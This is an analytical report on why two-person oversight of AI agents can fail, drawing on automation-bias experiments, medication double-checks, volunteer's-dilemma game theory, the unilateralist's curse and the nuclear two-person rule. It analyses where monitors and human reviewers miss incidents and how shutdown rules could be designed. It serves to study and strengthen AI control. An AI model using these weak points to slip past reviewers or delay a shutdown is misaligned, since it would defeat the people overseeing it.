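A second reviewer of an AI agent's actions is therefore most likely to relax when the first reviewer is nearly always right, which is also when the organisation has least reason to suspect a problem. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has entered their own would remove the cue, but it would also slow the response to urgent problems the first reviewer had found. An organisation could hide only approvals and pass on alarms immediately, but reviewers would soon learn that no alarm means approval.

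The experiment didn't test whether a second person could prevent an unnecessary shutdown by catching the first person's false alarm. The simulated partner never marked a harmless spot, so second inspectors had no false alarms to remove. They also raised few false alarms themselves, but this may mean only that they had become reluctant to add marks.

### Two-person crews and automated advice

Even if both people work hard, they may make the same mistake because they trust the same machine. When one cause defeats several checks that were supposed to be independent, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated advice. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't announce it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without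 checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an automated aid that told them when to respond to an instrument or a point on the map. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid still improved overall performance from 84 correct responses to 89 and did harm only when it failed, but supervisors are there to catch those failures.

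Another experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. The aid again missed six events, and it also gave six wrong instructions. All participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. On average, they made 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and crews did no better than individuals. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found crews and individuals equally prone to both kinds of error.

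Only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to monitor, so the second crew member did not fully duplicate the first. The experiment didn't record who looked at which instrument. The crews may have failed because each member left the checking to the other, because both trusted the aid, or because the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. A parallel study with professional pilots had no solo group, so it can't show whether trained crews do better than trained individuals.

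Skitka also tried changing the instructions. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's messages made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them worked better. Participants who received this training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The training didn't reduce omission errors, where the aid gives no message for a trained person to doubt and nothing prompts them to look.

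An AI company that relies on automated monitors to raise alerts faces the same difficulty. A second person on call adds little protection against an incident the monitor misses, because neither person has a reason to start looking. To catch it, at least one of them would need to examine some of the agent's activity that the monitor has not flagged.

### Which kinds of accountability help

The Berlin experiments suggest that people check more when somebody will look at their individual results, but results with pilots are less clear. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation could lead them into omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to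 double-check it and made fewer errors.

That comparison was made after the event, so it can't show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember expected warning signs that had not been there. Even professional operators may therefore give investigators a sincere but false account of what they remember seeing before a shutdown.

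Accountability had a clearer effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task. The automated aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers held them accountable.

The results may differ because sharing the task had hidden who did what in the Berlin pairs, and feedback made each person's work visible again. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, individual records should help most where a shared procedure hides individual work, as when two reviewers approve an agent's action under a single team login. They should help less where each operator already has a named duty and takes it seriously.

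### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, particularly when giving medicines. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the right patient, drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shows or tells the second what to confirm. Both kinds of check end with two signatures, so they look alike in the records.

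For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues directly observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but seldom independently (conclusions reproduced in IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*). Primed checks were very common but reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

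Patient Safety Learning (2020) adds, in a summary of the same title, that errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules didn't require. Nurses may ask for a second opinion when they have a real doubt, and a colleague who hears the doubt may look harder. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have been less prone to error anyway.

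Trials that compare one nurse with two are rare, and most have serious weaknesses. In 1992 Kruse and colleagues reported on 129,234 doses in three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Errors fell from 2.98 per thousand doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. The researchers counted errors from charts and voluntary reports, which probably missed most of them, since published estimates for hospitals run to 20% or more of doses. A smaller simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) observed 43 pairs of nurses directly. When hospital policy required a double check, 33% detected a wrong dose and 100% detected a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when it required only a single check. However, the two conditions used different medicines, and nurses may be more careful with insulin than with a sedative whatever the policy.

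In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that high-quality evidence of better patient outcomes from double checks is still lacking. They note that nurses carry out between about half and nearly all of the required checks, depending on the setting. Reasons for skipping them include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses may also leave responsibility to the other checker, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record checks have improved compliance, but few researchers have evaluated these measures well.

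Compliance with a double-checking rule can be high even when the second check is an empty routine. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses needed two signatures but often lacked the people and time for two real checks. It described the resulting primed checks as "performative at best". Some nurses thought an independent check was pointless for a familiar patient and medicine. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Her reasoning is sound on most days, and experience is unlikely to prove her wrong, because usually nothing goes wrong when a nurse skips the check.

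Staff also perform incomplete checks when they know they are in an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors in opioid handling, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most commonly checked item.

Surveys of hospitals add little. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug, and they should have done worst if double-checking were the explanation. Units probably also differ in how many of their errors they notice and report.

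*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), responds to a systematic review that found too little evidence of a benefit. The ISMP agrees that good studies are scarce but advises hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. That advice is reasonable given the weak evidence, provided that hospitals use the checks for the cases that matter most. The findings about primed checks are a stronger reason to change practice, because hospitals spend a great deal of nurses' time on them with no measured benefit.

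Cymek reviews studies in which two radiologists read the same mammogram. Some found slightly more cancers with two readers, while others found no difference or a gain outweighed by false alarms. In one comparison, second readers who couldn't see the first reader's result found marginally more cancers than those who could, but also raised slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured how hard each radiologist searched, so they can't show whether loafing explains the modest gains.

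### When a second checker is worth having

A second checker can help even if both people put in less effort than they would alone. The gain is likely to be largest when one person misses many targets, as in the simulated mammograms, where a solo inspector found only 40% of them. When one person is already more reliable, a smaller drop in effort is enough to cancel the gain. Cymek recommends human redundancy mainly when individuals fall far short of the required standard, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and checkers have no competing tasks.

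The benefit also depends on what the organisation does when the checkers disagree. In the blinded experiment, pairs found 6.4 of every nine targets if a mark from either person counted. The averages imply that the two members of a pair both found the same target only about two times in nine, fewer than the 3.6 that one person found alone. If all reviewers must agree before halting an AI agent, adding a second reviewer could therefore make a halt less likely. Letting the reviewers share their evidence would recover some of the loss, but only if the doubtful one is willing to be persuaded.

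Letting either person halt the agent leads to more false alarms. Pairs in the blinded experiment raised 3.0 false alarms in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Where a full stop would be disruptive, a company could let either reviewer pause the agent while both examine the evidence.

Second checks also take time from other work, as the nurses' 107 hours per thousand doses show. A company that requires two people to approve every routine action an agent takes will probably get many quick second signatures. It would do better to require two independent reviews for only a few dangerous actions and give both reviewers enough time.

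Airport security systems test whether screeners are still looking by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans of real bags. This also makes targets less rare and gives screeners practice at detecting them. A company could similarly plant harmless but suspicious actions in the logs that its reviewers examine and record who catches them. This would measure each reviewer separately and provide the individual feedback that restored effort in Berlin. Planted incidents are riskier for live shutdown alerts, because operators who have seen many drills may mistake a real emergency for a drill and wait for somebody to confirm it.

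## What mathematics says about sharing a decision to stop

Two operators are watching an AI agent. Each recognises nine out of ten real emergencies and mistakes one harmless alert in twenty for an emergency. They judge every alert independently, and each votes to stop the agent when an alert looks like an emergency. How well they do as a pair depends on the rule for combining their votes.

If either operator can stop the agent, the pair misses an emergency only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they stop 99% of emergencies. But they leave a harmless alert alone only if both judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they wrongly stop the agent for 9.75% of harmless alerts. If both operators must agree to stop it, they stop it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of emergencies and wrongly stop it for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless alerts.

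| Who must vote to stop | Emergencies stopped | Harmless alerts that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One operator working alone | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |

With two operators, letting either one stop the system reduces missed shutdowns but increases unnecessary ones, and requiring both to agree does the opposite. Three operators with a two-vote rule make fewer errors of both kinds than a single operator would, but this takes more staff, and the first operator to see the danger has to wait for a colleague.

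### Lost effort and shared blind spots

The Berlin experiments found that people often check less when they share the task. If either operator can stop the agent, the pair does no better than one diligent person once each operator's detection rate *d* has fallen so far that

1 − (1 − *d*)² = 0.9.

When either of two operators can stop the system, the second adds no benefit if sharing the work cuts each person's detection rate from 90% to about 68%. With three operators, the break-even rate is 54% each. For two operators, it is 90% each if one person alone would catch 99% of emergencies, but 23% if one person would catch only 40%, as in the mammogram experiment. When both must agree, each would have to catch 95% of emergencies for the pair to match one person who catches 90%, which leaves no room for loafing.

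These figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that half of each operator's misses have a common cause, such as a monitor that shows both of them nothing unusual. Both operators then miss 5% of emergencies for that reason, and each independently misses about one in nineteen of the rest. The pair catches 94.7% of emergencies instead of 99%, and adding more operators who watch the same monitor could not raise this above 95%.

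Common causes also weaken the protection that an all-must-agree rule gives against wrong stops. If half of each operator's false alarms come from the same misleading display, both operators will agree on a wrong stop for about 2.6% of harmless alerts, ten times as often as if their errors were independent.

Safety engineers have a standard method for estimating human error that accounts for dependence between people's actions. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the method adjusts the chance that a second action fails according to how strongly it depends on the first, using five levels from zero to complete dependence. At complete dependence, the second person always fails when the first does, so the second check adds no protection.

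Adding people can make a system less safe. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) made this argument about guards at nuclear facilities. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three explanations, common-cause failure and shirking, but not the third, overcompensation. An extra operator who merely does nothing can't lower the chance that somebody else raises the alarm, so an extra operator can do harm only by affecting the others, for example by making them relax too much or by having the power to disable a control they all rely on.

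### When everyone hopes that somebody else will act

An operator who sees an emergency may still hesitate if stopping the agent has unpleasant personal consequences, such as having to explain a ruined training run to an angry manager. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game with this structure. Each of *n* players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to act. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit *b*. Each player who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. Diekmann linked this worst outcome to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

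A player who expected the others to do nothing would act, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. A player who expected somebody else to act would wait and keep the whole benefit. If nothing distinguishes the players, they can reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, where each abstains with the same probability *q*. Acting brings a certain payoff of *b* − *c*. Abstaining brings *b* unless all *n* − 1 other players abstain as well. Players will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good:

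*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹)

Rearranging gives the probability that each player abstains, and raising it to the power *n* gives the probability that nobody acts:

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, a person alone always acts, but groups sometimes fail.

| Players | Each one abstains | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
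| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches *c*/*b*, or 20%. Lowering the cost of acting reduces this chance sharply. If the cost were 2% of the benefit instead of 20%, a group of five would fail less than 1% of the time. A company could lower the cost by promising not to penalise reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary, provided staff believe the promise.

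The game has other equilibria in which exactly one player acts and everyone else relies on that player. Strangers choosing simultaneously can't tell who that player should be. Naming one operator to respond to each alert solves this without making anyone more public-spirited, because the named operator knows that nobody else will act and the others have good reason to wait. The arrangement fails if that operator is asleep, so it needs a backup who will notice when the operator doesn't respond.

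The benefit *b* is what the outcome is worth to the person deciding, not to the public. An operator who would suffer personally for a wrong stop but lose little from a leak of other people's data may have more to lose than to gain by stopping. Such an operator would do nothing even when alone, so the problem would not be diffusion of responsibility.

### What people do in the game

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that individuals hold back more in larger groups, but seldom find that larger groups fail more often. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to twelve people. As groups grew, each person was less likely to volunteer, but it also became less common for nobody to volunteer. This pattern fits a model in which players sometimes depart at random from their best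 choice, since a larger group has more people who might act when in theory they should wait.

In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), 648 people played a game once in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31% of people in groups of 3 volunteered, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. In groups of 15, the equilibrium rate is 5%, but 20% volunteered, and about the same share volunteered in the larger groups. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but a third of the groups of 3 had none at the lower cost, and more than half had none at the higher cost.

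Even if somebody eventually acts, they may act too late. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) had groups of one, two or four people decide how many seconds to wait before rescuing another participant, who started with 20 points and lost one every second. The rescuer lost 4 points. Everybody knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so they did not have to judge the emergency from ambiguous signs such as smoke or from their colleagues' silence.

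| People who could help | Each helps immediately | Each never helps | Victim eventually helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Most people who held back in larger groups were delaying rather than refusing. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence that they still accepted some responsibility but hoped to avoid the burden of acting. An appeal to duty may therefore do little for operators who already intend to act if nobody else does. A short deadline or a named responder would give them less reason to wait.

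Victims did somewhat better in larger groups on average, although a lone bystander was the most likely to help immediately. In a similar experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker reviews, groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but two-thirds of those did so in the last moments. Waiting until just before the deadline to stop a dangerous agent would be safe only if the group knew when the deadline was.

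Larger groups may also succeed more often because some people won't act even when alone. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) modelled and tested when a group does worse than one person. A simple version follows from the equations above. If a quarter of people never act, one person fails 25% of the time. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, a willing person doesn't trust a stranger enough to wait for them to act, so a pair fails only when both are unwilling, about 6% of the time. But if only 2% of people never act, willing people trust each other enough to wait, and a pair fails 4% of the time, twice as often as a person alone. A group of five fails as often as one person when about 13% of people never act. In theory, then, sharing the decision does the most harm among dependable colleagues.

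Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments, partly to identify hate speech. After the paid task, each worker could volunteer for a second round, and a single volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, although nearly all remembered the team's size. Workers who expected others to volunteer were more willing to do so themselves, the opposite of what the game predicts.

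When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the pay, team size did have an effect. Operators who believe their work is important may therefore hold back less than players in a laboratory game. But the online volunteers gave up only a few minutes, and nobody could blame them for halting something valuable by mistake.

### When one mistaken person is enough

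In Diekmann's game, all the players agree that somebody should act. When people disagree about whether acting would do good, giving more of them the power to act alone creates the opposite danger, that someone will act when nobody should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but can misjudge what that is. Each member acts if they judge the action beneficial. The person with the highest estimate of the benefit therefore decides for the group, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high.

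The formula for the chance that at least one bystander helps also gives the chance that at least one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. *P* now stands for each person's chance of making that mistake, and the formula assumes that they judge independently.

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which an action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to 29% with two people, about 50% with four and 58% with five, even if no one is selfish, reckless or biased.

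The wrong stops described at the start of this section result from the same effect. If each of twenty employees can halt an agent, and each independently misjudges one harmless alert in twenty, a harmless alert that all of them see will lead to a stop 64% of the time. Release decisions have the same weakness if any one person can publish a model's weights, and a mistaken release is much harder to undo than a mistaken stop.

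Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to cases where one person can block an action that needs everyone's consent, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. If all the operators must agree to a shutdown, the one who most underestimates the danger decides whether it happens.

Sharing information before anyone acts is the most obvious remedy, but it takes time and doesn't always produce agreement. People can also adjust their own standards for acting. An operator who can act alone should ask what it would mean if everyone else had seen the evidence and decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if actions are good as often as bad and people's errors are as large as the typical stakes, each of two people should act only when they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations. With four people,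 the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

When everyone must agree to a stop, the adjustment goes the other way. A refusal makes a difference only when everyone else wants to stop, and their agreement is evidence of danger. An operator who would want strong evidence to stop the agent when acting alone should therefore consent on weaker evidence when a colleague has already asked for a stop. This assumes that the colleague judged independently and didn't copy someone else's alarm.

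Groups can instead agree to follow a procedure even when their members disagree about the facts. A majority vote works well in the model because one extreme judgement can't determine the result. Letting the tallest person decide also removes the group's bias towards action, but it gives no protection if that person is wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it.

The main objection is that dissenters acting alone seem to have brought about much of what people now regard as progress, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes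 better than failures, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

That reply applies to shutdowns. If operators already hesitate because a stop has bad consequences for them, telling them to be even more cautious about acting alone would make the problem worse. A company should find out whether it has too many stops or too few before trying to correct either.

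### Which mistake costs more

The right rule depends on how often alerts are real and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the two operators from the start of this section receive 1,000 alerts, of which ten are real emergencies. If either can stop the agent, they stop it on average in 9.9 emergencies and for 96.5 harmless alerts. If both must agree, they stop it on average in 8.1 emergencies and for 2.5 harmless alerts. The first rule catches 1.8 more emergencies but causes 94 more wrong stops, so it is better if missing an emergency is more than about 52 times as bad as a wrong stop.

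More generally, let *r* be the share of alerts that are real, *M* the cost of a missed emergency and *W* the cost of a wrong stop. For these two operators, letting either one stop the agent is better when

*M*/*W* > 0.53 × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half of all alerts are real, letting people act alone is justified when a missed emergency is at least about half as harmful as a wrong stop. If one alert in ten is real, a missed emergency must be nearly five times as harmful, and if one in a thousand is real, about 530 times. The case for letting people act alone is therefore stronger when a larger share of alerts are real.

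If operators make independent errors and don't reduce their effort when sharing the decision, a lone operator is never the best choice, counting only the harm from missed emergencies and wrong stops, not wages. Moving from one operator to a pair in which either can stop the system adds nine percentage points of detection and 4.75 points of false alarms. Requiring both to agree subtracts the same amounts, so whenever one change increases the expected harm, the other reduces it. When one alert in a hundred is real, requiring two votes out of three does better than both kinds of pair if a missed emergency is between about 3 and 500 times as harmful as a wrong stop.

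The same ratio explains why a broad shutdown may need a second opinion when pausing a single agent doesn't. Cutting off a service that hospitals depend on could endanger people, which brings *M* and *W* closer. A mistaken nuclear launch is the catastrophe, so the calculation favours requiring agreement. Operators may also apply a different ratio from their employer's if they expect all the blame for a wrong stop but only a share of it for a missed one.

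### Who could have prevented the outcome

Logicians say responsibility is diffused when more than one person could have prevented the outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao studied whether any procedure can avoid this. They represent a decision as a branching tree in which people take turns and see every earlier choice. A person is responsible for the result if, at some point on the path to it, they could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did.

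Consider an engineer who decides first and an analyst who decides second. This definition gives the following verdicts:

| Rule | What they do | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop | Engineer stops the agent | Stop | Nobody |
| Either can stop | Engineer passes, analyst stops it | Stop | Analyst |
| Either can stop | Both pass | Agent keeps running | Both |
| Both must agree | Engineer refuses | Agent keeps running | Nobody |
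| Both must agree | Engineer agrees, analyst refuses | Agent keeps running | Analyst |
| Both must agree | Both agree | Stop | Both |

The first verdict is odd because the engineer caused the stop. But the engineer could not have guaranteed that the agent would keep running, since the analyst might have stopped it. Logicians use the term "responsibility gap" for an outcome that nobody is responsible for.

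Naumov and Tao prove that with two people, the only way to rule out diffusion is to make one of them a dictator, someone who can bring about any possible result regardless of what the other does. With three or more people, a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one person can decide the result. For example, a duty manager might assign each alert to either the engineer or the analyst, and whoever receives it makes the final decision. The manager can't guarantee a stop or prevent one, and the other colleague has no say, so exactly one person is responsible for whatever happens.

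The proof's central idea is that responsibility diffuses whenever an earlier choice rules out some results and a later choice still matters. Suppose that one branch of the tree can end with the agent running and another can't. If the agent ends up running, the person who chose the branch could have prevented it by choosing the other one, and the person who made the final choice could have prevented it too. Unless they are the same person, responsibility has diffused. To prevent this, every final decision-maker must still be able to choose any result, which makes that person a dictator at that point.

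An elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill or pass it over the President's veto, so in this model Congress is a dictator. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

Research on responsibility gaps leads to a similar conclusion. Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone sees the earlier choices, a procedure avoids gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The result no longer holds when there is a third option, such as pausing the agent.

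Neither the diffusion theorem nor the gap theorem for visible choices covers people who vote simultaneously. A secret majority vote among three people never produces diffusion, but only because no voter can guarantee the result, so nobody counts as responsible under the test. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov give the example of three people who all vote to kill a cat. Most people would blame all three, which suggests that the test misses part of what responsibility means.

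### Requiring more than one person to be responsible

Mohsen and Naumov label certain outcomes as harmful and look for procedures with "peer *k*-oversight", in which at least *k* people are responsible for each harmful outcome. They use Naumov and Tao's test of responsibility, except that the person must have been able to avoid all harmful outcomes, not just the one that occurred.

In the main example, six factories discharge waste in turn. Each can choose between two of three lakes, and each lake is within reach of four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four discharge into it. One manager controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either manager can spread three loads evenly, one to each lake. The other manager can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives four. If fish die, each manager could therefore have prevented it alone, so the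 procedure provides two-oversight.

When either the engineer or the analyst can stop the agent, they provide two-oversight against missed emergencies. If the agent keeps running and causes harm, each could have prevented it, and if one of them is malicious or asleep, the other can still act. Mohsen and Naumov note that two-oversight protects against one rogue participant, and (*k* + 1)-oversight against *k* participants who conspire. If the harm is instead a wrong stop, the either-can-stop rule can leave nobody responsible. Requiring both to agree provides two-oversight against wrong stops but none against missed emergencies. The designer must therefore decide which outcome to call harmful before choosing the rule.

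Some decisions can't provide two-oversight no matter how the designer divides them. Mohsen and Naumov prove that when a decision can provide *k*-oversight, *k* people are enough, and they give an efficient procedure for dividing the choices. A well-designed two-person safeguard therefore doesn't need a third person if the aim is only to have two people who could have prevented the harm.

Whenever harm is possible, two-oversight requires what a diffusion-free procedure forbids, so no procedure can satisfy both under this definition of responsibility. Both aims are reasonable. Naumov and Tao want to limit the number of responsible people so that they can't blame one another afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov want several people to be able to prevent harm, so that one person's failure isn't enough to let it happen.

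A different definition eases the conflict over blame. Some logicians hold a person responsible for removing the last chance of avoiding harm. When people take turns, at most one person can do this. If the engineer lets a dangerous agent run and the analyst then does the same, only the analyst is responsible in this sense, although either could have stopped it. An inquiry that used only this definition would excuse the engineer for ignoring the alert.

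Two people who could each prevent harm may both fail to act. A company might give an engineer ten minutes to respond to an alert before passing it to an analyst, so that only one person has the duty at a time. If stopping the AI agent is unpleasant and the engineer trusts the analyst to do it, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that the engineer will let the ten minutes run out. The handover should therefore come quickly, and the engineer should have to explain not responding even when the analyst stops the agent in time.

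## The nuclear two-person rule

The engineer and the analyst in the last example can each stop the agent without the other. The US armed forces use the opposite arrangement for nuclear weapons. They follow a two-person rule, which is an all-must-agree rule for two people, because they most want to prevent a dangerous act by one person acting alone.

### Two people who can catch each other's mistakes

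According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon, whether by mistake or on purpose. The Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each person must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. A guard who couldn't tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one would not qualify.

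The rule covers information as well as objects. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) bars any individual, courier team, or installation team from having access at one time to all the codes needed to enable or launch a weapon. Before certain tests, two people who did not help prepare the missile must do a final inspection, so nobody checks their own work. The rules also limit the number of people at each task to the minimum needed.

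Even under the two-person rule, the two people don't watch each other all the time. One of the two officers in a launch control centre may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if, for example, codes are exposed, a tamper seal is in doubt or the blast door is unsecured. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined officers twice that year because a crew left the blast door open while one member slept.

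### How a Minuteman launch works

The Minuteman III is a nuclear missile that stands ready in an underground silo. A squadron has fifty of them and five launch control centres, with two officers on duty in each.

A launch begins with a coded message, and both officers must check that it came from someone entitled to send it. At Delta One, a retired centre in South Dakota, they would then have unlocked a red safe containing two keys, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. As the commander called out each code, the deputy verified and repeated it. The officers then had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes a later version in which the crew first enables the missile, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol, and then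 turns a key and three other switches together.

All this produces only one launch vote, and a second must come from another crew or an airborne command post. The U.S. Air Force sets a timer of at least 30 minutes on a lone vote to give the other centres time to notice it and inhibit (block) the launch. The timer implies that a lone vote would eventually take effect if nobody inhibited it, although an officer told Wiese that one crew can't launch by itself. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately.

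Normally, at least two centres must be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, the Air Force must physically make the missile safe, for instance by locking its safety switch.

Both members of a crew must agree before it can vote, but votes from any two of the five crews are enough for a prompt launch. An officer can withhold the crew's vote simply by not turning a key, but this does not prevent a launch if two other crews vote for it. If each crew independently had a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order, the four or more refusals needed to block a prompt launch would happen about once in 2,200 times. Wiese adds that several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The reliability screening is also meant to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who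 might not launch when ordered.

### The president decides alone

The two officers check that an order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. The president has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Military leaders can advise the president, but the order doesn't need their approval or that of Congress, and neither can overrule it. Members of the armed forces are required to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and changes than to refusal. Some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. Bills introduced in Congress since 2025 would restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

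Refusing can also damage a person's career. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training as a missile officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

A company could adopt a two-key procedure and overlook the difference between confirming an order and being able to question it. If two engineers must confirm an executive's order to shut down an AI system, they protect the system against a forged order or a rogue colleague. They protect it against the executive's bad judgement only if they also have the right to question the order.

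### Replacing "launch" with "shut down the AI"

A two-person rule for launching missiles favors inaction, which is usually the safe error. If the same rule governs shutting down an AI agent, inaction leaves a dangerous agent running, and one person could cause that just by being unreachable.

Requiring two people to act can delay a stop even if both have perfect judgement, because one of them may be unreachable. If each can independently be reached within five minutes 95% of the time, requiring both would delay almost one stop in ten past five minutes, while allowing either to act would delay one in 400. These delays are in addition to the emergencies that a pair misses when either member misjudges the evidence, as calculated earlier.

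Shutting down an AI system is more like inhibiting a missile launch than launching a missile. A closer counterpart to a launch is giving the system new powers, for example by releasing its weights or connecting it to the internet.

| Missile procedure | Possible counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Two officers must turn their keys together | Two people must approve a release, a restart or wider access |
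| Another centre can inhibit an unauthorised launch | Anyone on duty can pause the system |
| A lone launch vote waits at least 30 minutes | One person's request for a broad shutdown takes effect after a short delay unless a colleague objects |
| The Air Force makes a missile safe if no second centre can inhibit it | Nobody runs an agent that only its operator can stop |

The delayed request in the third row deals directly with diffusion of responsibility, because the shutdown goes ahead when the timer runs out unless a colleague objects. Under an ordinary two-person rule, a colleague can prevent the shutdown by doing nothing. The delay would need to be much shorter than 30 minutes for an agent that is copying files, and it should apply only to broad shutdowns.

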